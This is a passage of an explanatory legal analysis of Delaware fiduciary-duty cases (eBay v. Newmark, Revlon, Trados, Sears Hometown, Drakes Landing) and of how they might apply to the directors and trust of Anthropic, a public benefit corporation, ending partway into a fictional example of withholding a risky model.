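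### The three measures

- A rights plan, commonly known as a poison pill, would let stockholders buy new shares for almost nothing if eBay acquired any more stock or an outsider acquired 15 percent. The new shares would shrink the buyer's stake, so in practice eBay could not sell its whole holding to one buyer.
- A staggered board put one seat up for election each year instead of all three at once. eBay had enough votes to win one seat out of three, but not enough to win a contest for a single seat.
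- A share offer gave stockholders one new share for every five on which they granted Craigslist a right of first refusal, meaning the right to match any outside offer. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9 percent, just below the quarter it would have needed to be sure of a seat even without the staggered board.

eBay sued, and Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, ruled on the measures after a nine-day trial. William Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, upheld the staggered board and struck down the other two. Because Newmark and Buckmaster had agreed to vote for each other as directors, he treated them as controlling stockholders, who owed duties to eBay in that role as well as on the board.

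The court reviewed the staggered board under the business judgment rule. Delaware law does not entitle a minority stockholder to a board seat, and eBay had given up its veto over charter changes by choosing to compete with Craigslist. The rule required only a rational business purpose, and keeping a competitor out of confidential discussions met that requirement.

Chandler judged the share offer by the much harder test of entire fairness, because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and profited from it as stockholders. They pointed out that eBay could have had the same terms. But under the 2004 contract each of them already held a right of first refusal over the other's shares, so they gave up very little by granting one to Craigslist, while eBay would have had to give up its freedom to sell. Chandler held that this difference was enough on its own to make the offer unfair.

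### Why the rights plan failed

Newmark and Buckmaster argued that the rights plan protected Craigslist's culture. They feared that after their deaths eBay would buy shares from their heirs, take control and charge for far more of its services. Directors can also use a rights plan, or poison pill, to protect themselves, so Chandler applied an intermediate test from Unocal, a 1980s takeover case. The directors had to prove that they reasonably saw a threat to a proper corporate purpose and responded to it reasonably.

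Chandler first rejected the defence on the facts. The two men hardly tried to prove that refusing to charge made Craigslist more profitable, and he found that they had adopted the plan to punish eBay for competing. He then rejected the defence as a matter of law. He admired their wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars when eBay invested. The directors of such a company must try to increase the value of its stockholders' investment. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. The two men could not use a rights plan to defend a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of the company for stockholders.

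eBay was not an especially sympathetic plaintiff. It knew how Craigslist operated when it invested, and evidence at the trial suggested that it had used Craigslist's confidential figures to plan Kijiji. Chandler protected it all the same. Had Newmark and Buckmaster been the only stockholders affected, he noted, nobody could have objected.

The ruling changed less at Craigslist than its language might suggest. eBay had not asked Chandler to make the company charge for more advertisements. He observed that Newmark and Buckmaster had the power to preserve the company's culture as long as they held a majority of the shares, but he did not decide whether the free listings were consistent with their duties. He cancelled the two unlawful measures but refused to make the men pay eBay's legal fees, because they had sincerely believed their actions were legal.

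### Ford's dividends and Revlon's auction

Chandler's principle was old. Its most famous statement comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), where the judges wrote that a business corporation is run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned a tenth. In the year to July 1916 the company made about $60 million. Ford then announced that the company would pay no more special dividends. He cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned to roughly double the factory and build an iron smelter. He said he wanted to employ more people and help them build up their lives, and his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money.

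The judges accepted that a company may spend money on humanitarian projects incidental to its business, such as a hospital for its employees, but held that directors had no power to adopt "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". Yet they let the expansion go ahead, because judges "are not business experts" and Ford could raise his prices again at any time. They ordered only a large dividend. Even if the company had paid the roughly $24 million for all its building plans at once, it would have had nearly $30 million left in cash and bonds. The judges agreed with Ford's side that such a business must always keep a considerable cash balance, but pointed out that sales brought in large sums of cash every day.

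A Michigan decision does not bind Delaware's courts, but in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (Moore, 1986), the Delaware Supreme Court imposed a stricter version of the duty on directors who are selling their company. When Pantry Pride made a hostile bid for Revlon at $45 a share, Revlon's directors adopted a poison pill. The court approved this defense because the directors reasonably thought the price was too low and the pill helped to raise it.

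Once the bidding had made a break-up of Revlon inevitable, the directors became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". But they ended the auction for a bid only a dollar higher than Pantry Pride's, partly to placate Revlon's noteholders, who were threatening to sue. The court said that directors may consider other groups if stockholders also benefit in some rationally related way, but not during an auction. The distinction makes sense because stockholders who are about to sell for cash won't be there to benefit later from how the company treated others.

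Lawyers still advise boards on this basis. As Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm's guide updated in June 2026, summarizes the rule, a board that sells control of a company must take reasonable steps to get the best price available. (The rule works differently for a PBC.)

### How much room directors keep

The business judgment rule covers most decisions, since few are takeover defences or sales of the company. Chandler wrote that under this rule his court does not question a rational judgment that a charitable gift, higher pay or a particular corporate culture will ultimately benefit stockholders. In support, he cited the Yale law professor Jonathan Macey, who thinks directors may do things that don't seem to maximize profits if they can plausibly connect them to a business purpose that benefits stockholders in the end.

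Craigslist's free listings would probably have passed this test. Buckmaster testified that the company owed its success to its community-service mission. Chandler suggested a commercial explanation: free advertisements attracted a vast number of users, and New York property brokers and employers gladly paid to reach them. A board that gave this reason would claim to be giving up revenue now for the company's later benefit, which is sense (a) of acting against shareholders' interests. Its members might care mainly about the users, and might even suspect that stockholders would never get the money back, which would make the decision sense (b). A court would rarely discover this, so directors can often benefit outsiders at stockholders' expense by calling the decision an investment in the company's future.

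The description does not make the decision lawful, and a court may reject it after a trial. Chandler had more than a thousand exhibits, including emails and Buckmaster's private notes, and he concluded that the two men had "cloaked this decision in the language of culture". Directors are much safer with a business reason that they actually believe. People usually have several reasons for what they do, and the business judgment rule does not require the commercial reason to be the one directors care about most.

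### Is this a real constraint?

Some scholars deny that the law puts stockholders first. The law professor Lynn Stout argued in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) that the Michigan court's famous line was an offhand remark. She and Macey debated her further claim, that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule, in *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008). Rhee (2023) calls the line gratuitous. Stephen Bainbridge of UCLA disagrees. He argues in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the judges could not have ordered the dividend without first finding that Ford was running the company mainly for other people's benefit.

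The opinion gives Stout some support on this point, because the judges also wrote that the company's finances alone made refusing to pay a dividend look arbitrary. They might have ordered the dividend even without the famous sentence. But her view of Delaware law has not held up well. Chandler ruled against Craigslist two years after she wrote, and boards still have to follow Revlon, which she had called a dead letter. Bainbridge quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who accused scholars on Stout's side of the debate of trying to "pretend that directors do not have to make stockholder welfare the sole end" of running a company.

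The sceptics have a better argument about enforcement. Litigation and Trial's *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) quotes a commentator who thought corporate law merely allows social responsibility to exist "behind the shield of the business judgment rule", and treats Chandler's ruling as a rebuttal. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* reports that many commentators read the ruling as decisive proof that a for-profit company may pursue only stockholder wealth. Yet the two positions are compatible, because courts do not check whether directors meet every duty they owe.

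Ford, Newmark and Buckmaster all lost after admitting in court that they had aims other than profit, but Craigslist's rights plan and share offer would have failed even without the admission. Chandler held that the rights plan was unreasonable even if the culture deserved protection, because Newmark and Buckmaster would control the company whether or not eBay sold its shares. The share offer failed because its terms were unfair.

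Candour matters more in decisions that the business judgment rule covers. The rule presumes that directors honestly believe they are acting in the company's best interests, and directors lose that presumption if they announce that they are not. A board with a plausible commercial reason is therefore better off giving that reason than declaring that it is sacrificing stockholders' interests. Boards can thus benefit from telling investors less about why they act, which is an uncomfortable feature of the law.

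The constraint is real but narrow, because the courts protected stockholders' money, votes and freedom to sell far more readily than they questioned what a company sold or how much it charged. Ford could go on cutting prices and building factories, and Craigslist could go on offering free advertisements. The courts stepped in when directors withheld cash the company did not need, issued themselves shares on unfair terms, restricted the sale of an investor's stake or favoured a bidder for the wrong reasons.

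Commentators also disagree about whether a company can opt out of the duty to maximize stockholders' wealth. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) describes one camp that regards the duty as a default that companies can change, and another that cites the Craigslist ruling to show that it is mandatory. Laster's remark in McRitchie that a charter may reshape directors' duties favours the first camp. Newmark and Buckmaster had relied on Craigslist's culture rather than a charter clause, and Delaware did not yet offer the PBC form.

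### Trust-appointed directors without a PBC

Suppose Anthropic were an ordinary corporation and its trust-appointed directors kept a profitable model off the market. Fear of an accident that could ruin the company would be a good defence, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess a decision about what to sell. But if the directors acted purely to protect outsiders, their conduct would be much like what the Michigan judges said Ford could not do. A court that learned of this motive could find them disloyal, as the Delaware Supreme Court did with Revlon's directors, in which case an exculpation clause would not protect them from damages.

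They would also find it harder than most directors to keep quiet about their motives. The Trust exists to hold the company to a published mission, and Anthropic has warned investors that some decisions may conflict with their financial interests even in the long term. In an ordinary corporation, plaintiffs would quote such statements as evidence of the directors' motives. The directors could reply that investors knew this when they bought their shares, but eBay won even though it had also known about Craigslist's mission.

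The directors would have the least freedom in a sale. If a careless AI company offered more for Anthropic than a careful one, under Revlon they would have to seek the higher price, even if they feared what the buyer would do with the technology.

The Trust's power to elect directors would probably survive a court challenge, for much the same reason that Craigslist kept its staggered board. Delaware law expressly permits both arrangements, and investors bought their shares under a charter that gave the Trust this power. New defences would be riskier. If the directors learned that investors were gathering votes for a stockholder override and adopted a poison pill to stop them, they would have to prove that the pill promoted the company's value to its stockholders, and showing that the Trust was important to everyone else would not be enough.

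## Trados and Sears Hometown: what an appointed director and the appointing holder owe

Even if the Trust's right to elect directors is secure, it is less clear what those directors owe the Trust, and what the Trust owes other stockholders when it removes one of them. No Delaware court appears to have answered either question for a body with no money at stake. Travis Laster, the judge who dismissed the McRitchie suit, wrote the two closest rulings. One concerns a group of venture capital firms and the other a billionaire investor, so applying them to Anthropic requires inference.

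### How the common stockholders of Trados got nothing

Trados sold translation software. From 2000, venture capital firms bought preferred stock in it and put their own people on its board. Preferred stock carries special rights written into the charter. The most important at Trados was a liquidation preference, the sum that preferred holders collect from a sale of the company before common stockholders receive anything. Unpaid dividends of 8 percent a year added to this sum, which had reached $57.9 million by 2005.

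Trados's revenue grew every year, but too slowly for the venture firms. According to *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), the firms' directors on the Trados board began looking in 2004 for a way to exit the investment. They hired a new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, to repair the business and sell it. They also promised senior managers a share of the sale price, so that they would favour a sale even if their common stock earned nothing from it. In July 2005 a rival, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million in cash and stock.

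| Recipients | Share of the $60 million | Share without the managers' bonus plan |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and other employees in the plan | $7.8 million | None |
| Preferred stockholders | $52.2 million | $57.9 million |
| Common stockholders | None | $2.1 million |

The plan reduced the preferred holders' payout by a tenth and eliminated the common stockholders' payout. Marc Christen, who owned about 5 percent of the common stock, sued the directors. He argued that they should have kept Trados independent because the common stock had no other chance of being worth anything.

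### Directors do not work for whoever elected them

Laster held that directors must try to increase the corporation's value for its residual claimants, who own what remains after it meets its contractual obligations. At Trados these were the common stockholders. The board had to honour the preferred stock's special rights, as it would any contract, but it had no fiduciary duty to make those rights pay off. No single group of stockholders may instruct the directors, who must use their own judgment and "need not cater to stockholder whim."

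Jesse Fried, who later criticized mission guardians, and Mira Ganor had proposed a more permissive rule. They read an earlier Delaware case, Orban v. Field, as making directors' duties depend on who controls the board, so that directors elected by the preferred holders may promote those holders' interests at the common stockholders' expense. Laster rejected this reading in a footnote. He thought the common stock in Orban had been worthless, so its holders lost nothing when the preferred holders took the whole price.

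The rejected rule would have let the Trust's directors claim the right to put its purpose first because it had elected them. Without that rule, a trust-appointed director who simply carries out the trustees' wishes probably breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the trustees are right. The trustees may try to persuade the director, and may succeed, but the director has to make the decision and, at a PBC, do the balancing.

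In one respect the Trust has a weaker claim on its directors than the venture firms had. Those firms had put money into Trados. Class T stock carries no economic rights, so the Trust is not a residual claimant at all. Its power over board seats resembles the special rights of preferred stock, which a board must respect but has no fiduciary duty to enhance. The Trust might therefore have to rely mainly on the wording of the charter if the board found a way to reduce its influence. (Courts do look harder at directors who interfere with stockholders' votes, so it would not be defenceless.)

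A charter might be able to change this. Delaware law lets a charter reassign the board's powers, but Laster declined to say whether a charter could also change whom the directors serve. He insisted only that any such change be explicit, and he would not infer one from the common stockholders' acceptance of a typical venture capital deal. The same reasoning would defeat an argument that Anthropic's investors agreed to obedient directors by buying shares in a company with a Trust. Anthropic's charter does explicitly change its directors' duties by making the company a PBC, but the resulting duty is to balance interests, not to obey the Trust.

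### Six conflicted directors and a fair price

Six of the seven Trados directors had a conflict of interest. Campbell and Jochen Hummel, a co-founder, stood to receive $2.34 million and $1.09 million under the bonus plan. Three others were venture capitalists who owed duties to both Trados and their own funds. Delaware law does not relax the duty of loyalty for directors with such dual duties, so these three had a conflict if their funds' interests differed from those of the common stockholders.

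Laster used an example from Fried and Brian Broughman to show how the interests of preferred and common stockholders can differ. A company must pay its preferred holders $50 million on a sale before anyone else is paid. In a year it will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal probability, and a buyer offers $45 million today. If the company sells, the preferred holders take the whole $45 million. If it waits, their expected payout falls to $25 million, while the common stockholders' rises from nothing to $20 million.

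The venture capitalists also had to consider how they spent their time. Sameer Gandhi of Sequoia Capital testified that time was his most limited resource, and that he would rather spend it on something new that might become another Google. The sixth conflicted director, Joseph Prang, had invested in Sequoia's funds and ran a company that Sequoia had backed. Laster found that this history gave Prang a sense of "owingness" that compromised his independence. Prang also had his own stake in the preferred stock.

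Because most of the board had conflicts, the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. They had set up no independent committee, sought no separate vote of the unconflicted common stockholders and obtained no outside opinion on whether the price was fair. Klaus-Dieter Laidig, the one director whose independence Christen did not challenge, admitted in a deposition that the board had never discussed the common stockholders' separate interests. At trial the others testified, almost in unison, that they had served all the company's stakeholders. Laster noticed that the interests they described tended to coincide with their own. Hummel, for instance, was pleased that the Trados brand would survive because he could keep it on his CV.

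Trust-appointed directors will also tend to explain their decisions by citing the interests of everyone affected. That explanation is legitimate in a PBC, but a judge will find it much more convincing if the board's records show that the directors considered what stockholders would lose.

The Trados directors still won, because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. Their expert used Campbell's optimistic business plan but still valued the whole company at only $51.9 million, less than the liquidation preference. The venture firms would not invest more and had no obligation to, and new investors would not come in without them. Laster thought that Trados could probably have stayed in business, but that it had no realistic chance of becoming worth more than the preference, which grew as dividends accumulated. Zero was therefore a fair price for the common stock, and on these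 facts the unfair process was not a breach in itself.

Anthropic's directors could not use this defence, because the company's stock plainly has value. If they held back a profitable model, stockholders would lose some of that value.

### Is loyalty to a body with no money at stake a conflict of interest?

The answer could decide a lawsuit. If loyalty to the Trust gave all four of its appointees a conflict, Anthropic's board would have a conflicted majority, as at Trados. The directors would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and of the PBC safe harbor, which covers only disinterested decisions. They might then have to prove entire fairness, which requires fair dealing and a fair price, for a decision not to sell something.

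There is a good argument that directors elected by the Trust have no conflict. The Trados sale paid the venture directors' funds and left the common stockholders with nothing, whereas the Trust receives no money however the board votes. Being elected by the Trust does not make directors its trustees or employees, and they owe it no separate fiduciary duty. Laster accepted that a director may serve two bodies without a conflict if their interests coincide, and the Trust's purpose matches Anthropic's. Section 144's rule on directors appointed by an interested party also supports this argument. David Berger, one of the lawyers who designed the Trust, had earlier defended the Trados directors, so the designers presumably understood the advantage of giving the Trust almost no financial claim.

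The opposite answer is possible because courts do not define loyalty only in terms of money. The rule about serving two masters depends on whether their interests diverge. Laster quoted a colleague's warning about "a range of human motivations, including but by no means limited to greed" to explain why courts examine sales of companies closely. That range could include gratitude and conviction. A director who owes a prestigious seat to the trustees, and hopes to keep it, might feel something like Prang's "owingness". Even where the documents match, the purposes could also diverge in practice if the trustees came to give safety more weight than a board doing its balancing properly would.

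The argument against a conflict is stronger for a director whose only tie to the Trust is the appointment. Prang's sense of obligation came from years of business with Sequoia, which stood to gain from the sale. If gratitude for a board seat were enough to create a conflict, nearly every director would have one. The answer would probably change if a director also served as a trustee or had promised the trustees a particular vote. Even a director with no conflict can be disloyal by following the trustees' orders instead of judging what the company should do.

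### Eddie Lampert removes two directors

Trustees who cannot give directors orders can still replace those who reject their advice. Eddie Lampert used the same power in April 2019 at Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, a retailer in which his funds held a majority of the stock. Its Hometown business, a chain of small shops, was losing more money every year, while its Outlet business, which sold scratched and discontinued appliances, had just become profitable. A committee of independent directors wanted to close every Hometown shop within eight weeks, sell off the goods and keep Outlet running. The committee's financial adviser thought this could make the shares, then trading at around $2, worth as much as $9.58 each.

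Lampert expected closing the Hometown shops to be a disaster. Independent dealers ran nearly all of them under contracts that the company had no right to end early, and the committee's lawyer later conceded that closing the shops could have led to more than 400 arbitrations. Management had assumed that these claims would cost the company very little. Lampert offered $2.25 a share for the whole company. The committee asked for $9.50 and let him know that it would start closing shops if they didn't reach a deal.

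On April 15 Lampert used his votes to amend the bylaws so that the closure plan would need the approval of 90 percent of the board at two meetings at least 30 business days apart. He also removed the two members of the three-person committee who he thought were most determined to go ahead with the plan, and filled their board seats with people connected to one of his financial backers.

Whether a controlling stockholder may use its votes to block a board's decision depends on the facts. *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Laster, 2024) rejected minority stockholders' argument that a controlling stockholder may never do so. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court let a majority holder impose a bylaw that required the directors to act unanimously. But in 2004 the Court of Chancery struck down a similar bylaw imposed by Conrad Black, the controlling stockholder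 of Hollinger International, who had promised in writing to support a sale process and then tried to stop the board from defending that process.

Laster held that a controlling stockholder who votes to change the status quo must not harm the corporation or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Directors owe more, because they must actively promote the corporation's best interests. A controlling stockholder who preserves the status quo has even more freedom than one who votes to change it. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders' Fiduciary Duties* (2024) advises that controlling stockholders may refuse to sell, vote against a transaction or decline to vote without triggering their fiduciary duties.

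Laster applied enhanced scrutiny to decide whether Lampert had met his duties. This was the intermediate test that Chandler had used for Craigslist's rights plan. Lampert had to prove that he acted in good faith for a proper purpose and chose a reasonable way to achieve it. Laster found that he had, believing his testimony and agreeing that the liquidation plan ignored serious liabilities. Lampert had prepared no detailed analysis, but he had decades of experience in retail and, as the largest stockholder, the most to lose. Later events supported his view, as the company raised much less than it had expected when it tried to close just 121 shops in bankruptcy.

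Lampert lost over the buyout that followed. With the plan blocked, the one remaining committee member saw no realistic alternative to a deal with Lampert, who bought out the minority for $3.21 a share, including their part of the proceeds from selling Outlet to another buyer. Because Lampert was on both sides of the deal, he had to prove that it was entirely fair. He sincerely believed that it was, but he could not prove it. Laster awarded the minority another $1.78 a share, or about $18.3 million. The law firm Morris James (2025) gives the damages as 87 cents a share in its account of a later ruling. Montgomery (2025), in *Chancery OKs $9.4M Deal To End Sears Take-Private Suit*, reported that the court had approved a $9.37 million settlement.

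### If the Trust removes a director

Anthropic's trustees could be in Lampert's position if two trust-appointed directors joined a board vote to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous. The trustees might remove both directors and elect replacements, who would vote to withdraw the model. No court has ruled on such a case. But if the Trust is a controlling stockholder, it would presumably owe the same limited duties as Lampert and might have to justify the removals under the same test.

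The Trust would have some advantages over Lampert. The charter gives it the power to remove directors, and it would be removing only those it had elected itself. Lampert had business agreements with Sears Hometown that might have affected his judgment, whereas the Trust would gain nothing financially. A court might also be more lenient if the trustees replaced a director when no decision was in dispute. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that Laster did not decide whether enhanced scrutiny applies on such a "clear day".

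But Lampert had his own money at stake, which helped persuade Laster that Lampert had been careful. Because the trustees have no money at stake, they would need other evidence of care, such as the technical advice they had taken and an honest estimate of what withdrawing the model would cost.

The hardest question would be whether the Trust had harmed stockholders intentionally. The trustees would know that withdrawing a profitable model loses money, and plaintiffs would argue that anyone who knowingly causes a loss intends it. The trustees would reply that they meant to prevent an accident and accepted the loss in order to do so. At a PBC, the trustees seem to have the stronger argument. The directors may lawfully accept such a loss after balancing the interests involved, and it would be strange if a stockholder, whose duties are lighter, could not vote for directors willing to do so. At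 an ordinary corporation, the plaintiffs would have a much better chance. Even at a PBC, the trustees could not simply invoke the safe harbor, because it protects directors' decisions and not stockholders' votes.

Trustees would take a greater risk by trying to run the company through the directors. A controlling stockholder who has "moved into the boardroom", in Laster's phrase, owes all the duties of a director. A trustee might take on those duties by telephoning directors with instructions, or by offering a seat on condition that the new director withdraw the model. Openly removing a director and appointing a successor without conditions would be legally safer, though the successor might disappoint the trustees too.

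The trustees' legal position would be strongest when they refused to act. If Jones Day's summary is right, the Trust could refuse to let its Class T stock be converted into common stock and would not have to justify the refusal to anyone.

### Delaware's 2025 amendment

All of this depends on whether the Trust is a controlling stockholder. Lampert clearly was, since he held more than half the votes. Courts used to decide less obvious cases on their facts, and Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law* reports complaints of "scope creep" in who counted as one. In March 2025 the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) became law and put a definition into section 144(e) of the Delaware Code. A holder is now a controlling stockholder if it meets any one of these tests:

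- It controls most of the votes in general elections of directors, or in the election of directors who together cast a majority of the board's votes.
- It has the right, by contract or otherwise, to have nominees of its own choosing elected to a majority of the board.
- It controls at least a third of the votes for directors and has enough authority over the running of the business to put it in the same position as a majority holder.

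A holder with power over a majority of the board seats is therefore a controlling stockholder, however little of the company it owns. The Trust appears to qualify because it holds the only Class T share, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the general vote, so it probably qualifies too, which would give Anthropic two controlling stockholders. This is a reading of the statute, and no court appears to have tested it on a purpose trust.

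The amendment also gives controlling stockholders new protection. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Delaware Statutory Amendments Provide 'Safe Harbors'* (2025), the old section 144 had no safe harbor for their conflicts of interest. Under the new version, a court will generally leave alone a controlling stockholder's deal with the company if either informed independent directors or the unaffiliated stockholders approved it. According to Croke Fairchild's *Delaware Enacts Senate Bill 21*, a deal to take the company private needs both approvals, or the controlling stockholder must show that it was fair. Lampert never sought a separate minority vote on his buyout, so he would have had to prove it was fair even under the new version.

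Critics of the change accused the bill's backers of giving in to powerful insiders to protect the state's income from company taxes, according to Baker McKenzie's *Delaware overhauls significant elements of its corporate law*. Mirvis (2025), in *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, defends the amendment as a return to Delaware tradition, but acknowledges doubts raised in a serious academic paper about whether the amendment's text achieves what its supporters promised.

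The safe harbors would probably matter little to the Trust. They cover deals between a company and its controlling stockholder, and acts that bring that stockholder a benefit the others do not share. The Trust receives no money for removing a director. A plaintiff could argue that the Trust benefits when its mission advances, since the statute is not limited to financial benefits, but the natural reply is that this benefit goes to the public.

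A new limit on damages matters more to the trustees. Laster noted in Sears Hometown that the statute behind exculpation clauses does not cover controlling stockholders. The amendment now protects them from damages for breaching the duty of care, whatever the charter provides. If the trustees removed a good director through gross carelessness, a judge might still reverse the removal, but the Trust would not have to compensate stockholders for their losses. Plaintiffs could win damages only by showing that the trustees had been disloyal or had acted in bad faith, for example by intending to harm the stockholders.

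## Drakes Landing, 2026: the first ruling on directors of a public benefit corporation

A PBC's directors have better protection than the trustees who may have elected them, because the PBC safe harbor covers directors' balancing decisions. Delaware wrote that protection into its statute in 2013, but no judge there explained in a written decision how it worked until July 29, 2026, when Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery ruled in a case about a student lender that had run short of cash.

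### The MPower financing

MPower Financing lends to international students who want to attend college in the United States. It had lent more than $600 million, and in late 2024 it seemed to be nearing profitability. But its agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025. In October 2024 it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed.

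Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, together held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock. On January 20 they offered MPower $15 million. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million on the condition that they could convert their debt into shares at $2.04 each. MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. The conversion would raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85 percent and cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

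The board approved the terms but kept the right to look for better ones. Two directors designated by Tilden Park did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian. The committee told Gordian to look for the same amount of money with much less dilution. Outside investors had nine days, from March 6 to March 15, to study the company's figures and make an offer. According to the complaint, Gordian failed to approach obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered $20 million.

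MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers recommended letting the stockholders vote on the deal. One of the Tilden Park designees objected. Holders of more than half the stock then asked the board in writing for a vote, but the committee approved the deal on March 28 without one. By then the loan had grown to about $28 million and the conversion price had risen to $2.25. Tilden Park gained the right to appoint four directors and King Street three, and MPower could no longer issue shares, borrow, merge or replace its managers without the consent of both.

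Stockholders with nearly 30 percent of the common stock sued the committee's members for breaching their duties, and the two firms for aiding and abetting the breach. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, dismissed the whole suit before trial and barred the plaintiffs from filing it again. At that stage a judge has to accept the facts alleged in the complaint as true, so the suit failed even on the plaintiffs' account of events.

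### What PBC directors must aim for in a sale

Nobody seriously disputed that the deal would transfer control of MPower. In an ordinary corporation, the Revlon rule would have required the directors to seek the best price reasonably available. Whether it applied here depended on whether it was an instruction to directors or a reason for courts to examine directors' actions more closely, and Delaware judges had described it both ways.

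Cook reasoned that an instruction to pursue only the best price does not bind PBC directors, because it contradicts their balancing duty. But the reasons for closer court review still hold, since selling control of a company can tempt directors and their advisers whatever form the company takes. Cook therefore suggested that courts might apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He didn't decide whether they should, and Reed Smith, a law firm, points out that he never applied the test, so boards can only guess what it would involve.

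Cook cited an article by Leo Strine, the former chief justice, who observed that under Revlon a board cannot consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward of the company's assets. The board of a public benefit corporation can consider this, so if a careless AI company outbid a careful one for Anthropic, the directors could choose the careful one, provided they counted the lower price as a cost to stockholders.

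Directors might still have to bargain hard. Cook also cited a 2014 article in which Frederick Alexander and others suggested that judges might defer to how a PBC board divides value between stockholders and the public, but check more strictly whether the board had obtained as much value as it reasonably could. Cook did not rule this out. A board that accepted a low price in return for binding safety commitments would probably pass the stricter check, but one that accepted a low price because it negotiated badly might not.

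### The three tests of the safe harbor

Cook could leave these points open because the safe harbor settled the case. Under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, a PBC director's balancing decision satisfies the director's duties to the corporation and its stockholders if:

- the director was informed,
- the director was disinterested,
- and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

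Plaintiffs have to allege facts suggesting that a decision failed at least one of these tests. MPower's stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They mainly complained that it had searched poorly for other investors, which Cook treated as a claim that the committee was not informed.

The statute does not define "informed". Normally a court would ask whether directors had been grossly negligent, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. In a sale of control it might ask only whether they had acted reasonably. Cook did not choose between these standards because he thought the plaintiffs failed under both. They had admitted they could not show gross negligence. On reasonableness, a PBC board must inform itself about all three interests it has to balance, and the search for better terms concerned only the stockholders' money.

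The plaintiffs also argued that the committee had not balanced the three interests at all. They raised this only in a later brief, too late to add it to the complaint, and had no facts to support it. Cook noted that they had not tried to use their right as stockholders to inspect the company's books and records. This explains some of the advice lawyers have since given boards. For example, Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, recommend that PBC boards record in their minutes how they considered each interest.

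On the third test, Cook read the statute's phrase about ordinary, sound judgment as a reference to waste, an old and very narrow ground for challenging directors. A company wastes its assets only if it gets "nothing whatsoever" for what it gave. MPower had received cash that it badly needed, so there was no waste, even if the price was very poor.

A decision that passes all three tests breaches no duty, whereas exculpation removes only the damages for a breach. This difference defeated the claim that Tilden Park and King Street had aided a breach, because there was no breach to aid. For the same reason, if stockholders accused Anthropic's Trust of helping directors breach their duties, the claim would fail as long as the directors' decision was within the safe harbor.

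Greco and Guarnera describe the safe harbor as a "statutory business judgment rule". The comparison is fair, but PBC directors can be more open about their motives. The men who ran Craigslist damaged their case by saying openly that they did not seek to maximize the company's value. PBC directors can say that they accepted a loss to benefit the public, because the statute requires them to consider the public. They are better off recording that reason in the minutes than inventing a commercial one.

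### How far the ruling reaches

Drakes Landing is a trial court's decision on the pleadings, so Cook heard no witnesses. The Delaware Supreme Court could rule differently in another case. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no appeal and no later ruling on the same questions. Published comment had come mainly from law firms and focused on price, as in Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026).

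The dispute was also about whether the committee had sold control too cheaply. The plaintiffs did not accuse it of giving up money to help students. Cook found only that they had not properly alleged that the committee failed to weigh the students' interests. He did not find that it had weighed them. No Delaware court has yet ruled on a PBC board that openly takes a large loss for its mission.

The reasoning should also apply to a deliberate sacrifice for the mission, because the safe harbor covers any decision that involves the balancing duty, and such a sacrifice involves it more obviously than an emergency loan does. But MPower's committee was trying to save a company that was about to break its agreements with its lenders, and its opponents had conceded a great deal. A judge might ask harder questions of a healthy company that chose to give up billions.

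### An invented example: withholding a model for six months

This example and its numbers are fictional. An AI company is a listed PBC worth $500 billion, with a billion shares trading at $500 each. Its charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit and contains a standard exculpation clause. A trust with no financial stake elects four of its seven directors.

The company finishes a model that, in tests, gives amateurs real help in attacking power grids. The four trust-appointed directors vote to withhold it for six months while engineers improve its safeguards. The other three vote to release it. The delay costs the company $5 billion in profit, or $5 a share. Before voting, the board read the safety team's report, an outside review of that report, an estimate that the delay would cost between $4 billion and $6 billion, and a memo on the customers waiting for the model. The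 minutes show that the board discussed all of these documents.

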